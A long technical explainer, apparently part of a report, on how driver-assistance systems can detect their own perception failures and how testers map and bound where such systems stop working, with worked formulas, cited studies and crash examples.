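The simplest monitors measure the quality of the picture and ignore its content. To measure sharpness, software can compare each pixel's brightness *I* with that of its four neighbours:

L = I(left) + I(right) + I(above) + I(below) − 4I.

The Laplacian of a camera image is large at edges and close to zero in smooth areas, so its variance across part of the image falls when the view blurs or fades. Fog that reduces contrast to a fraction *t* of its clear-air value multiplies that variance by t². For objects 100 m away when visibility is 150 m, *t* is about 0.14, so the variance drops to about 2 per cent. Software can detect glare by counting the pixels at their maximum value, and dirt by finding patches that hardly change while the car is moving.

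Empty roads and snowfields look smooth too, so a threshold strict enough to catch fog may also flag ordinary winter scenes. A looser threshold warns too late, as Tesla's visibility function did in some of the crashes NHTSA reviewed. Image-quality checks also cannot detect an unfamiliar object in plain view, because a sharp, well-lit picture of an overturned lorry passes all of them.

### Scores from the model's output

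Another option is to use the confidence that a classifier already computes. The maximum softmax score is its highest confidence in any class *c* for an image *x*:

s = max p(c|x).

This score depends only on the differences between the class scores. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives "car" 10 and "truck" 0 for one image, and gives them 2 and −8 for another. Its confidence in "car" is 0.99995 both times, although the second image produced much weaker evidence. The energy score, for which *MM++* (2026) gives the formula, keeps that information:

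S = T log Σ exp(f(c)/T).

Here f(c) is the score for class *c*, and T is a constant that the engineer chooses. With T = 1, the energy score is 10 for the first image and 2 for the second.

Both methods fail when an unfamiliar object, such as a boat on a trailer, produces strong evidence for a familiar class. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier learns only to distinguish the classes it was trained on. The methods can also mistake ordinary but ambiguous objects for unfamiliar ones. A distant van can be hard to tell from a small truck, so the classifier's confidence is low although nothing in the scene is unusual.

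### Distance from the training images

Before it classifies an image, a network turns it into a list of numbers called features. A monitor can store the features of the training images and measure how far a new image lies from them. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) describes a version that averages the features over the whole image and takes the distance to the 50th-nearest training image. The Mahalanobis distance also allows for how much each feature normally varies:

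D² = min (z − μ(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ(c)).

Here *z* is the new image's features, μ(c) is the average for class *c*, and Σ describes how the features vary together. The minimum is over the classes. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a shift of 5 in the first adds 25 to D², while the same shift in the second adds 0.25.

Distance measures fail when the network has not learned the features that distinguish unfamiliar objects from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen unusual image as more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, and their features overlapped.

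In larger models, keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the researchers needed examples of the unusual images to choose those features, and the features that worked best for one kind of image worked badly for others. A carmaker can't choose features this way for a type of trailer that doesn't exist yet, because it would have no example images.

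A monitor that averages the model's uncertainty over all pixels can also miss a small object. If an unusual trailer fills 2 per cent of the image, and uncertainty is 0.9 on the trailer and 0.05 everywhere else, the average rises only from 0.05 to 0.067.

### Disagreement among models, sensors and maps

Several models looking at the same scene should give similar answers if the scene is easy. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, ran five detectors on a simulated car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the detectors' confidences:

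σ = √[(1/M) Σ (p(m) − μ)²],

where p(m) is the confidence of detector *m*, μ is the average and M is the number of detectors. If three detectors report the sign with confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 and the other two report nothing, σ is 0.43. If all five report nothing, σ is zero, the same as when all five are certain.

Such a shared miss occurred in one run, when a parked ambulance partly hid the sign in clear weather. At 25.55 m, the distance the car needed to stop, the detectors' average confidence was close to zero. Confidences cannot be negative, so all five detectors must have missed the sign, leaving almost no disagreement to measure. They disagreed widely only when the car was closer, and their average did not reach the required 0.75 until about 13.5 m. All five had been trained on the same public collection of photographs, which may have given them the same weaknesses.

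Fog and a low sun weakened detection most. The test was lenient in rain because it used the stopping distance for a dry road, while the researchers' formula gives a stopping distance of about 51 m on wet asphalt.

A monitor can also compare sensors. If the camera and radar each estimate the distance *d* to a vehicle, with typical errors σ(cam) and σ(rad), the mismatch is

r = |d(cam) − d(rad)| / √(σ(cam)² + σ(rad)²).

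Suppose the camera places a vehicle at 90 m with a typical error of 8 m, and the radar places it at 60 m with a typical error of 1 m. The 30 m gap is 3.7 times the sensors' combined typical error, too large to be ordinary measurement error. This comparison fails when both sensors miss the vehicle. It also gives false alarms when the radar picks up a bridge or sign that the camera correctly ignores.

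The stored map provides another check. When its speed limit differs from the one on the signs, as it did before the Philadelphia crash, the mismatch is evidence of roadworks, and the car could respond by monitoring the driver more closely. However, a map can stay out of date long after the work has finished, so a mismatch can also occur where there are no roadworks. And if a closure is missing from the map and the camera misses the closure sign, the car has no mismatch to detect.

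### When the detector misses an object

A missed vehicle is the hardest error to catch because the detector draws no box around it and gives no confidence score for it. If four vehicles are in view and the detector finds three, with confidences of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.90, all the available scores are high despite the miss. False detections are easier to find. *Failing to Learn* (2017) notes that test drivers can flag phantom objects because the car often stops or swerves for them.

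Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, found that confidence works poorly for this purpose. They ran a lidar detector on nuScenes and counted a frame as an error if the detector missed any road user up to 50 m ahead and within 5.5 m to either side. A monitor based on the highest confidence in each frame had an AUROC of 0.436, which is worse than guessing. The likely reason is that crowded scenes lead to more misses but are also more likely to contain at least one object that the detector finds with high confidence.

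The alternative is to look inside the detector. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, trained a separate network on the internal features of a traffic-sign detector to find signs it had wrongly discarded. Yatbaz and colleagues apply a similar idea to road users:

1. The software records the detector's internal activity at two depths in the network.
2. It summarises each channel of that activity by five numbers: the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles.
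3. A small network reads the summaries of four frames, which together span 1.5 seconds, and estimates the probability that the detector has missed something.

This raised the AUROC to 0.704, and the small network needs only 0.16 milliseconds per estimate. The alarm does not show which object is missing or where it is, so the car would have no information about what to avoid. The monitor was also trained on 3,040 frames in which the detector missed something, and it may not detect a miss that arises in a new way.

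### Why most alarms are false

Unfamiliar conditions are rare, so even an accurate monitor gives mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of those frames and falsely flags 5 per cent of the others. In 100,000 frames, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and wrongly flags 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary ones. The share of alarms that are right is

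95 / (95 + 4,995) = 1.9 per cent.

At 30 frames a second, a monitor that wrongly flags 5 per cent of ordinary frames would give the driver about 5,400 false alarms an hour. For half of its alarms to be right, it could flag only about 0.1 per cent of ordinary frames.

A stricter threshold again produces fewer false alarms but more misses, as the table shows for the missed-object monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues tested. The last column is based on their test set, in which 918 of the 6,019 frames contained a missed object.

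| Frames with a miss that the monitor catches | Good frames it flags | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 18% |

About 15 per cent of all the frames contained a miss, so at the strictest setting a frame that triggers an alarm is little more likely to contain a miss than one picked at random. Dangerous misses are presumably much rarer on the road, so the share of correct alarms would be even lower.

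### Evidence from several frames

Waiting for several suspicious frames in a row can remove many false alarms. If errors in successive frames were independent, the monitor in the base-rate example would flag three consecutive ordinary frames with a probability of 0.05³, or 0.0125 per cent, and three consecutive unfamiliar frames with a probability of 0.95³, or 86 per cent. If unfamiliar conditions last at least three frames, the share of correct alarms would rise from 1.9 to 87 per cent.

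Successive frames are not independent, because they show nearly the same scene. A shadow that causes a false flag in one frame is probably still there a thirtieth of a second later. If each false flag has a 90 per cent chance of recurring in the next frame, the probability of three in a row is 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 4 per cent. Only about 2.3 per cent of the alarms would then be right, even if the monitor lost no correct alarms. Frames further apart are more independent, but waiting for them delays the alarm.

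In tests by Yatbaz and colleagues, using four frames instead of one improved the monitor only slightly, raising the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. With the threshold set to catch 95 per cent of the detector's misses, the share of good frames falsely flagged fell from 81.8 to 75.9 per cent. The monitor predicted misses 1.5 seconds ahead almost as well as it caught current ones, but this may only mean that an object the detector misses now is likely to stay missed.

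Some errors become visible afterwards. When a car predicts another vehicle's path, it can compare the prediction with where the vehicle actually goes. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats this as the problem of noticing, as quickly as possible, that a stream of errors has changed. A simple method for such problems keeps a running total:

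W(now) = max(0, W(before) + e − k),

where *e* is the latest error and *k* is an allowance for normal errors. Suppose *k* is 1 m and the errors rise from 0.5 m to 1.5 m. The total stays at zero at first and then grows by 0.5 with every frame. An alarm threshold of 2.5 takes five frames to reach, and a threshold of 5, which gives fewer false alarms, takes ten. At ten frames a second and 75 mph, the car travels 17 m in the first case and 34 m in the second. The method works only for vehicles the car has detected, because it makes no predictions about the others.

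A driver-assistance system may have little time to gather evidence of an unfamiliar condition. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's software stops tracking the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. At ten frames a second, all 14 misses would take 1.4 seconds.

### Tests on unusual driving images

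*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan et al., 2025) tested whether monitors could tell ordinary city images from images with fog, rain or strange objects. Most of the monitors used the outputs or features of a road-scene model trained on the ordinary images. The best one took features from Grounding DINO, a large model pretrained on varied images, and used a second network to estimate how probable those features were in ordinary driving. The table shows AUROC.

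| Monitor | Real obstacles on the road | Artificial objects | Dense artificial fog | Artificial rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Nearest training images | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Size of the model's gradients | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Grounding DINO features | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The energy score was no better than guessing in any of the four tests. The gradient method recognised bad weather almost perfectly but failed on artificial objects, so a good result for one kind of unusual input does not carry over to another.

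Even the best monitor did less well in real rain. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of ordinary images, it accepted 35 per cent of real rainy images as normal, compared with 4 per cent of snowy ones. Keser and colleagues point out that the artificial images show drops on the lens, whereas the real ones show only rain in the scene. The monitor also accepted 36 per cent of images with light artificial fog and none with dense fog. That may be acceptable, since light fog often impairs a detector only slightly, but the alarm may come only after the fog has thickened.

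### Tests on the model's actual errors

An image classifier can mislabel ordinary images and label unusual ones correctly, so Guérin and colleagues calculated how many of a classifier's errors a perfect detector of unusual images would catch. Even when the unusual images showed objects of classes unknown to the classifier, the detector missed more than 7 per cent of the errors in most tests, all on ordinary images. With blurred, pixelated or brightened images, it missed a larger share and rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

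*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested whether three unusual-input scores could predict when a detector would miss a person in everyday photographs. Their AUROCs were between 0.525 and 0.543. The paper's own monitor, which compares the detector's features with those of a large pretrained model, reached 0.929. It was trained on examples of the detector's failures, while the other three used only successes, so the comparison favours it. Still, the result suggests that a monitor needs to learn from examples of failure and not just detect unusual inputs.

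The monitor helped less in bad weather. In ordinary photographs, the detector found 64.3 per cent of the people overall and 84.5 per cent in the photographs that the monitor accepted as safe. In photographs with rain, snow or fog, the share rose only from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. The photographs are not from driving, and the researchers did not measure the computing time that running a second large model adds.

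In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) used road images to test a monitor that predicts whether a camera detector has missed a vehicle or person. The monitor combines features from four depths of the detector. They compared it with one that learns only from the detector's confidence scores.

| Dataset and detector | AUROC from confidence scores | AUROC from internal features |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.85 | 0.91 |
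| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The improvement nearly disappears on BDD100K, which has more varied weather and light than KITTI. Confidence scores did far better in Keser and Knoll's test than in the lidar test by Yatbaz and colleagues, probably because Keser and Knoll trained a network on the scores. The network could learn that certain patterns, such as many uncertain boxes, tend to accompany a miss, and the highest score alone doesn't contain these patterns.

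None of these tests measured whether an alarm prevented a crash. They also count a missed parked car at the kerb the same as a missed lorry in the lane. Keser and colleagues came closest to a practical test when they used their monitor to discard unfamiliar images from Indian roads. Keeping only the most familiar quarter raised a scene-labelling model's average overlap with the correct labels from 43.6 to 49.4 per cent. The remaining images were easier to label, but a driver-assistance system cannot discard three-quarters of its images while the car is moving.

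### From an alarm to a response

| Response | Intended effect | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | The driver looks up and checks the road | Drivers learn to ignore the warning |
| Slow down | The car needs less distance to stop | A delay, or a surprise for traffic behind |
| Hand over | The driver steers and brakes | A sudden change of control for no reason |
| Stop | The car does not drive further into the hazard | A stationary car in a live lane |

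Let P be the probability that an alarm is right, B the benefit of responding to a correct alarm and H the harm of responding to a false one. Responding makes sense if P × B is greater than (1 − P) × H. When 1.9 per cent of alarms are right, the benefit must be at least 53 times the harm. Easing off the accelerator may meet that condition, but an emergency stop on a motorway almost certainly does not. A sensible design would therefore slow the car gently at a low threshold and return control to the driver only at a higher one.

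Slowing early also makes the later steps easier. Reducing speed from 75 to 60 mph shortens the stopping distance from 130 m to 92 m on a dry road, and from 237 m to 160 m on snow. Slowing early is not enough if the next decision is wrong, as it was when Waymo's driverless car reached the San Antonio flood.

Stopping is the last resort when the driver does not respond. On a motorway at night, a car that stops in its lane becomes the kind of obstacle that both Fords hit. Pulling onto the shoulder is safer, but the car must find a clear path there using the same perception system that just triggered the alarm.

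### How long drivers take to respond

Most measurements of how long drivers take to resume control come from driving simulators. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking away from the road. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers who were asked to resume control when there was no emergency took between about 2 and 26 seconds.

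If a monitor takes half a second to raise an alarm and the driver takes 2.7 seconds to respond, a car at 75 mph (33.5 m/s) travels about 107 m before it starts to brake. It then needs another 80 m to stop on a dry road, or 187 m on snow. The tests by Yatbaz and colleagues covered objects that the detector had missed within 50 m, and at 75 mph an alarm about an object that close would come far too late.

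These times are only a rough guide to driver assistance. Many of the studies simulated more advanced systems that let drivers look away, whereas a Level 2 driver is supposed to be watching and could react faster. However, volunteers in a simulator expect something to happen, so they may react faster than drivers on the road. Takeover time is also usually measured up to the driver's first steering or braking, which may come before they understand the situation.

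### What gaze monitoring misses

A handover works only if the driver is ready to take over, so many cars use a camera to check where the driver is looking. The NTSB cites studies in which drivers using Level 2 systems handled phones and other devices more, and looked away from the road for longer, than when driving manually.

Euro NCAP sets stricter rules for its top safety ratings than the Fords in the two fatal crashes met.

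| | Ford Mustang Mach-E | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted together | Detects a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
| Resetting the timer | A brief glance at the road is usually enough | 2 seconds of looking at the road |

At 75 mph, a car travels 168 m in 5 seconds and about 100 m in 3. The rule for resetting the timer matters as much as the timer's length. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the road three times, for a total of one second, and each glance restarted Ford's countdown. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, which would have exceeded Euro NCAP's limit.

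A camera aimed at the driver's face also cannot always detect what the driver is looking at, such as the phone in the Philadelphia crash. Euro NCAP requires systems to detect phones held near the top of the steering wheel, but a driver who is drunk or lost in thought can look at the road without taking it in.

An alert also does not guarantee that the driver will stay attentive. The San Antonio driver received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact. At the second alert, his car was about 270 m from the stationary Honda, roughly twice the distance it needed to stop on a dry road. That alert was about where he was looking, not about the Honda, and he soon looked back at the car's screen.

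## Measuring where a system stops working

A late warning matters less if the manufacturer already knows which conditions the car cannot handle and has told the driver. Testers can find these limits by making conditions steadily worse until performance falls below a fixed requirement, or by counting failures over a long distance of ordinary driving. The first method is fairly cheap but relies mostly on artificial weather. The second uses real roads but takes an enormous amount of driving when the condition is rare.

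### One condition, then several together

A tester first chooses the requirement, the software version and the scenes, then adds fog in steps, changing nothing else. The last step at which the detector still meets the requirement is its limit for fog. Repeating the test with darkness and rain gives a limit for each.

Limits measured for each condition alone do not show how a system performs when conditions combine. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, give an example from three successive camera frames. With light fog alone or slight darkening alone, a detector met the requirement in all three. With both, it failed in the middle frame, where it found one of four vehicles.

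Testing every combination quickly becomes expensive. Nine levels each of fog, darkness and rain make 9³ = 729 combinations, and five conditions make 59,049.

### Mapping a detector's weather limits

Li and colleagues started from 7,481 labelled photographs in KITTI, a public driving dataset. Their software estimated the distance to each part of a scene and then added fog, darkness, rain, falling snow or snow on the ground, at nine strengths including zero. In the strongest fog, visibility is about 50 m. The vehicles and their labels stayed the same, so any change in a detector's score must come from the added weather.

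The researchers ran three general-purpose detectors on 4,201 weather settings, with up to three conditions at once. A detector passed a setting if its F1 score for vehicles across all the photographs was at least 0.65.

| Detector | F1, clear images | F1, medium fog and strongest darkness | Settings passed, of 4,201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 3,007 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 2,266 |
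| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 489 |

Of the three detectors, YOLO11s scored best on clear images and passed the most settings, but it was the only one to fail in medium fog with the strongest darkness. A carmaker that chose its detector by clear-weather scores would not have discovered this failure.

An F1 of 0.65 is a low threshold. A detector with no false alarms and a recall of R has an F1 of 2R/(1 + R), which reaches 0.65 when R is 0.48, so it could miss just over half the vehicles and still pass. The researchers chose 0.65 because it was the highest multiple of 0.05 that all three detectors reached on clear images. That works for comparing detectors, but a carmaker would need a stricter requirement, linked to the car's stopping distance.

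Their method, ALONSO, maps the boundary between passing and failing without testing every setting. For three conditions it works as follows:

1. Measure F1 at the centre and corners of the grid and at two random settings, 11 in all.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates F1 at untested settings from nearby measurements and attaches an uncertainty to each estimate.
3. Calculate the probability *p* that the detector passes each untested setting. The quantity *p*(1 − *p*) measures the doubt about that setting. It peaks at 0.25 when *p* is one half and is close to zero when the answer is nearly certain.
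4. Next, test the setting that should most reduce the total doubt across the grid.
5. Stop once no more than 10 per cent of settings remain uncertain after three updates in a row.

After seven measurements in one run with fog and darkness, one setting had an estimated F1 of 0.658 with a standard deviation of 0.078, so *p* was 0.54. Testing that setting gave an F1 of 0.643, a narrow fail, and made the estimates for neighbouring settings more precise.

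With three conditions, the method stopped after an average of 69.3 of the 729 tests. In 188 of 190 runs, it misjudged at most 5 per cent of the failing settings and at most 5 per cent of the passing ones. In the other two runs, Faster R-CNN failed at only six or thirteen settings in the whole grid, and the method missed one of them. Small groups of failing settings are easy to miss, and a system that is nearly ready for sale should have only small groups left. The method also reduced testing less when there were fewer conditions, needing about a quarter of the tests for two conditions and most of them for one.

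### Another detector, another view

A boundary measured for one detector is a poor guide to where another stops working. When Li and colleagues judged a detector by a different detector's boundary, 34.5 per cent of the pass-or-fail decisions were wrong, compared with 0.95 per cent when they used its own. Correcting for differences in the detectors' overall scores still left 12.3 per cent wrong with the same number of tests. A retrained version of the same detector may well need its boundary measured again, though the experiment did not test this.

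The researchers also predicted the boundary for a single new photograph, using its clear image and the measured results for other photographs from the same drive. They classified 77.76 per cent of the settings correctly with no tests on the new photograph and 81.95 per cent after four. Those four tests reduced the share of failing settings that the method wrongly passed from 22.2 to 16.1 per cent, which is still too high for deciding where a car may drive.

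Performance would probably be worse on a new stretch of road, because the researchers picked the new photographs at random from each drive and the reference set contained near neighbours of many of them. In a separate check, they copied the boundary of the most similar reference photograph. With this method, 24.1 per cent of decisions were wrong for randomly chosen photographs, but 38.7 per cent were wrong when they held out a continuous stretch of the drive, slightly worse than using the drive's average boundary. They leave open whether the boundaries hold in natural weather on a new route.

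### Stop signs in a simulator

Vassilev and colleagues used a requirement closer to what a car needs. In their stop-sign test, the detectors' average confidence had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance (25.55 m) of the sign.

The researchers tested three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction, with four degrees of obstruction, for a total of 3⁵ × 4 = 972 runs. A further 1,056 runs used harsher weather and more obstructions, including altered signs. Nine levels of each weather setting would have taken 236,196 runs, and the researchers acknowledge that testing every combination kept them from studying more factors. In the first set, the lowest sun position was 10 degrees below the horizon, so much of the apparent effect of a low sun comes from darkness rather than glare.

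Detection confidence can also rise and fall as the car approaches. In night-time rain, with an ambulance partly hiding the sign, average confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.55 m, fell to 0.55 at 13.55 m and passed 0.75 only at about 12.5 m. A test that recorded only whether the detectors ever found the sign would have counted this run as a success.

The researchers also made two runs with a real car while a person stood partly in front of the sign. At 10 mph, detection confidence dropped from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the sign was 10 m away, then recovered just before the 6 m stopping distance. At 25 mph, none of the detectors had found the sign by the 19 m stopping distance. These runs show that late and unstable detection also happens outside the simulator. Two runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, and they tested a partly hidden sign rather than bad weather. The simulator also simplifies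 weather and omits motion blur, so the exact limits measured in it may not apply on a road.

### Searching for failures instead of mapping them

Zarei and colleagues steered an image generator towards pictures that would cause errors, rather than working through a grid of conditions. The 6.58 per cent of pictures that caused an error therefore cannot be converted into failures per mile. A search that found no errors would not prove a detector safe either, because the generator might never have produced a scene that causes one.

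Such a search helps testers choose what to test next. Errors persisted when the researchers changed a car's colour or the season, or turned a picture into a short video, so the errors did not depend on one accidental detail. Missed cars tended to appear in low-contrast pictures with fog or rain, and false detections often appeared in pictures with roadside trees and signs. A tester could then vary contrast or roadside clutter in a controlled experiment.

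The explanations a language model wrote for each picture were much less useful. For car pictures in which the detector had made no error, the explanations correctly left out a given type of error only 17.5 per cent of the time. The experiments also used only camera images, so they did not test cars that combine cameras with radar or lidar.

### How closely artificial weather matches the real thing

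Simulated fog is cheap and repeatable, but *FogDrive* (2026), which presents a synthetic dataset with three densities of fog, advises checking any result against real measurements. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), detectors trained only on artificial fog did slightly worse in real fog than one trained only on clear images, which suggests that artificial fog differs from real fog in ways that affect detection.

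Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose checking a simulator by comparing its failure rate with the rate on the road. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25 per cent). They calculate an 83 per cent probability that the underlying rates are within two percentage points of each other. The simulator fails the check because they require 95 per cent. Even a simulator that passes may produce different failures from those on the road. Engineers can waste time on simulated failures that never happen in reality, and real hazards missing from the simulator can reach customers.

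Test tracks expose sensors to real water, but the artificial rain may not be realistic. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements at the CARISSMA facility, where a setting of 50 mm an hour produced about 31 mm an hour. In their own test area, only 2.4 m by 7.2 m, average rainfall along six paths ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 mm an hour. The artificial rain also contained too many small, slow drops compared with natural rain. A claim that a car coped with 50 mm an hour therefore means little unless the tester measured the rain along the car's path.

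A system can also score well in track tests by handling one exact arrangement of vehicles. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* warns that systems tuned to such narrow tests may perform worse after small, realistic changes. Euro NCAP has added these variations to its tests, and an appendix to its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) covers where they apply.

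### The rule of three

Counting failures on real roads avoids the problem of artificial weather. But a distance without failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. Suppose the probability of failure is *p* in each mile and the miles are independent. The probability of *n* miles without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

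(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 miles in fog without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or one failure per 1,000 miles. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 miles are too few to show it. If 0.1 per cent of driving is in fog, collecting those miles takes 3,000/0.001 = 3 million miles of ordinary driving. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7 divided by the number of miles driven in fog, so the tester would need roughly 4,700 miles in fog to support the same claim.

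Rarer outcomes take many more miles to measure. Liu and Feng estimated that human drivers have about one death per 100 million miles. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system does at least as well in fog would take 300 million fog miles without a death, or 300 billion miles of driving overall if one mile in a thousand is foggy. Makers therefore have to rely on more frequent events, such as missed vehicles or hard braking, and argue that these events predict crashes.

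### Why each condition needs its own limit

Three million miles without a failure support an overall claim of at most one failure per million miles, but they provide little evidence about fog. Zhao and colleagues write the overall probability of failure as a sum over conditions, each weighted by its share of driving, much like the training loss. If fog accounts for 0.001 of the miles driven and the car fails once per 1,000 miles in fog, this adds only one failure per million miles to the total. The overall claim could therefore be true even if the car failed 1,000 times as often in fog as the overall limit suggests.

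The next table applies the rule of three to the same 3 million clean miles. The shares are invented, and some of the conditions overlap.

| Condition | Share of driving | Clean miles | Upper limit on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All driving | 100% | 3,000,000 | 1 per 1,000,000 miles |
| Clear and dry | 90% | 2,700,000 | 1 per 900,000 miles |
| Rain | 7% | 210,000 | 1 per 70,000 miles |
| Work zones | 2% | 60,000 | 1 per 20,000 miles |
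| Fog | 0.1% | 3,000 | 1 per 1,000 miles |
| Fog in a work zone | 0.002% | 60 | 1 per 20 miles |

Medicine uses the rule in the same way. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups of patients, such as those in one age group.

A maker needs more data to state several limits than to state one. If it states 20 limits, each with 95 per cent confidence, one of them could easily be wrong. To have 95 per cent confidence in all 20 together, it needs 99.75 per cent confidence in each. That changes each limit from 3/n to about 6/n, so supporting the same limit takes twice as many miles.

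An experiment with real photographs shows that using one detector setting for all weather can hide poor performance in one condition. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) set a target of missing no more than 20 per cent of objects. With a single confidence threshold for fog, rain, snow and sand, the detector missed 25.1 per cent of objects in fog. With a separate threshold for each condition, it missed between 18.8 and 19.4 per cent. On the BDD100K dataset, using a threshold set on clear days meant that 28 to 36 per cent of objects were missed at night. Lower night thresholds met the target but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, far too many for a car to act on. The method also requires the car to identify the current condition, and the camera-based weather estimators tested could not distinguish fog from other conditions.

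Testers can collect miles in rare conditions faster by seeking those conditions out. If they divide 1,000 tests equally among 50 conditions, fog gets 20 tests, whereas random driving would include about one. But a condition that fills 20 per cent of driving also gets 20 tests instead of 200, so testers are more likely to miss a fault there. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither equal division nor random driving is always better. With either approach, testers need to know how common each condition is to calculate an overall failure rate.

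### What breaks such a limit

The derivation treats every mile as a separate trial, but neighbouring miles share the same fog, road and traffic. Suppose the 3,000 fog miles came from 30 mornings of 100 miles each, and the fog on a given morning was either manageable throughout or not. Then there were only 30 trials, and the upper limit is 3/30, or one foggy morning in ten. Cars running identical software are not separate trials either. For example, five driverless Waymo cars made the same error at a closure in one day.

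A software update changes the system under test, so strictly the count should start again. Discarding all earlier evidence may be too strict, however. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much of it a cautious assessor could keep when the season changes. In the paper's example, the assessor is 90 per cent sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and a thousand clean winter scenarios then count as only about 120 summer ones. The paper assumes unchanged software and leaves updates to future work. An update can improve a system in some conditions and make it worse in others, so the assessor would need a separate reason to believe that it had not made the system worse in fog.

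Conditions also vary within a category. If 2,700 of the 3,000 fog miles were in light fog, only 300 were in dense fog, and the limit on the failure rate in dense fog is one per 100 miles. A fleet tested in one region may meet a different mix of conditions when customers drive elsewhere. Boundary mapping shows how finely to divide a category. If a detector's performance collapses as visibility falls from 150 m to 100 m, a single limit for all fog is of little use.

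A test that records no failures may have missed some. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before relying on a count of zero. In tests of driver assistance, an attentive driver may brake before the system's mistake has any visible effect, so the record reflects the performance of the car and driver together rather than the software alone. Testers therefore have to count necessary interventions as failures, which requires judging what the car would have done without them.

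For a large carmaker, identifying foggy miles and system failures may be harder than driving enough miles. If each of the 3.2 million cars in NHTSA's Tesla investigation drove one mile with the system on, the fleet would cover more than 3 million miles. Tesla would still have to identify which of those miles were foggy and in which of the foggy miles the system failed. By its own account, it could not uniformly identify even crashes.

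Finally, testers can set limits only for conditions they have thought to list. Few would have listed a pickup towed backwards at an angle before two driverless Waymo cars hit one. The rule of three gives a rough upper limit on how often unlisted hazards may still appear. If testers found no new kind of hazard in 3 million independent miles, the rate could still be as high as one per million miles. A fleet that drives a billion miles a year could then meet up to 1,000 such hazards in that time.

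## Restricting use to tested conditions and reporting failures

To enforce an operating domain, the car has to measure a condition, compare it with a threshold and change what the system does. Describing the domain in a manual doesn't restrict use by itself. After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six carmakers to add safeguards that confine Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for, and asked NHTSA to develop a way to check those safeguards. NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, updated in April 2026, still lists both recommendations as open.

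### Turning a written domain into limits

A visibility limit must be something software can check, such as whether estimated visibility has stayed above 150 m for the last ten seconds, rather than "good visibility". The limit also works better with separate thresholds for switching off and back on. If both are 150 m, patchy fog could cause a string of handovers, but the same fog might cause only one if the system waits for visibility above 250 m before switching back on.

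| Limit | What the car checks | If that input is wrong or late |
|---|---|---|
| Lane width and markings | Camera and stored map | Old paint passes as a valid lane, and the system stays on |
| Permitted roads | Satellite position against a map | The car accepts a side road beside the motorway, or a road that has changed |
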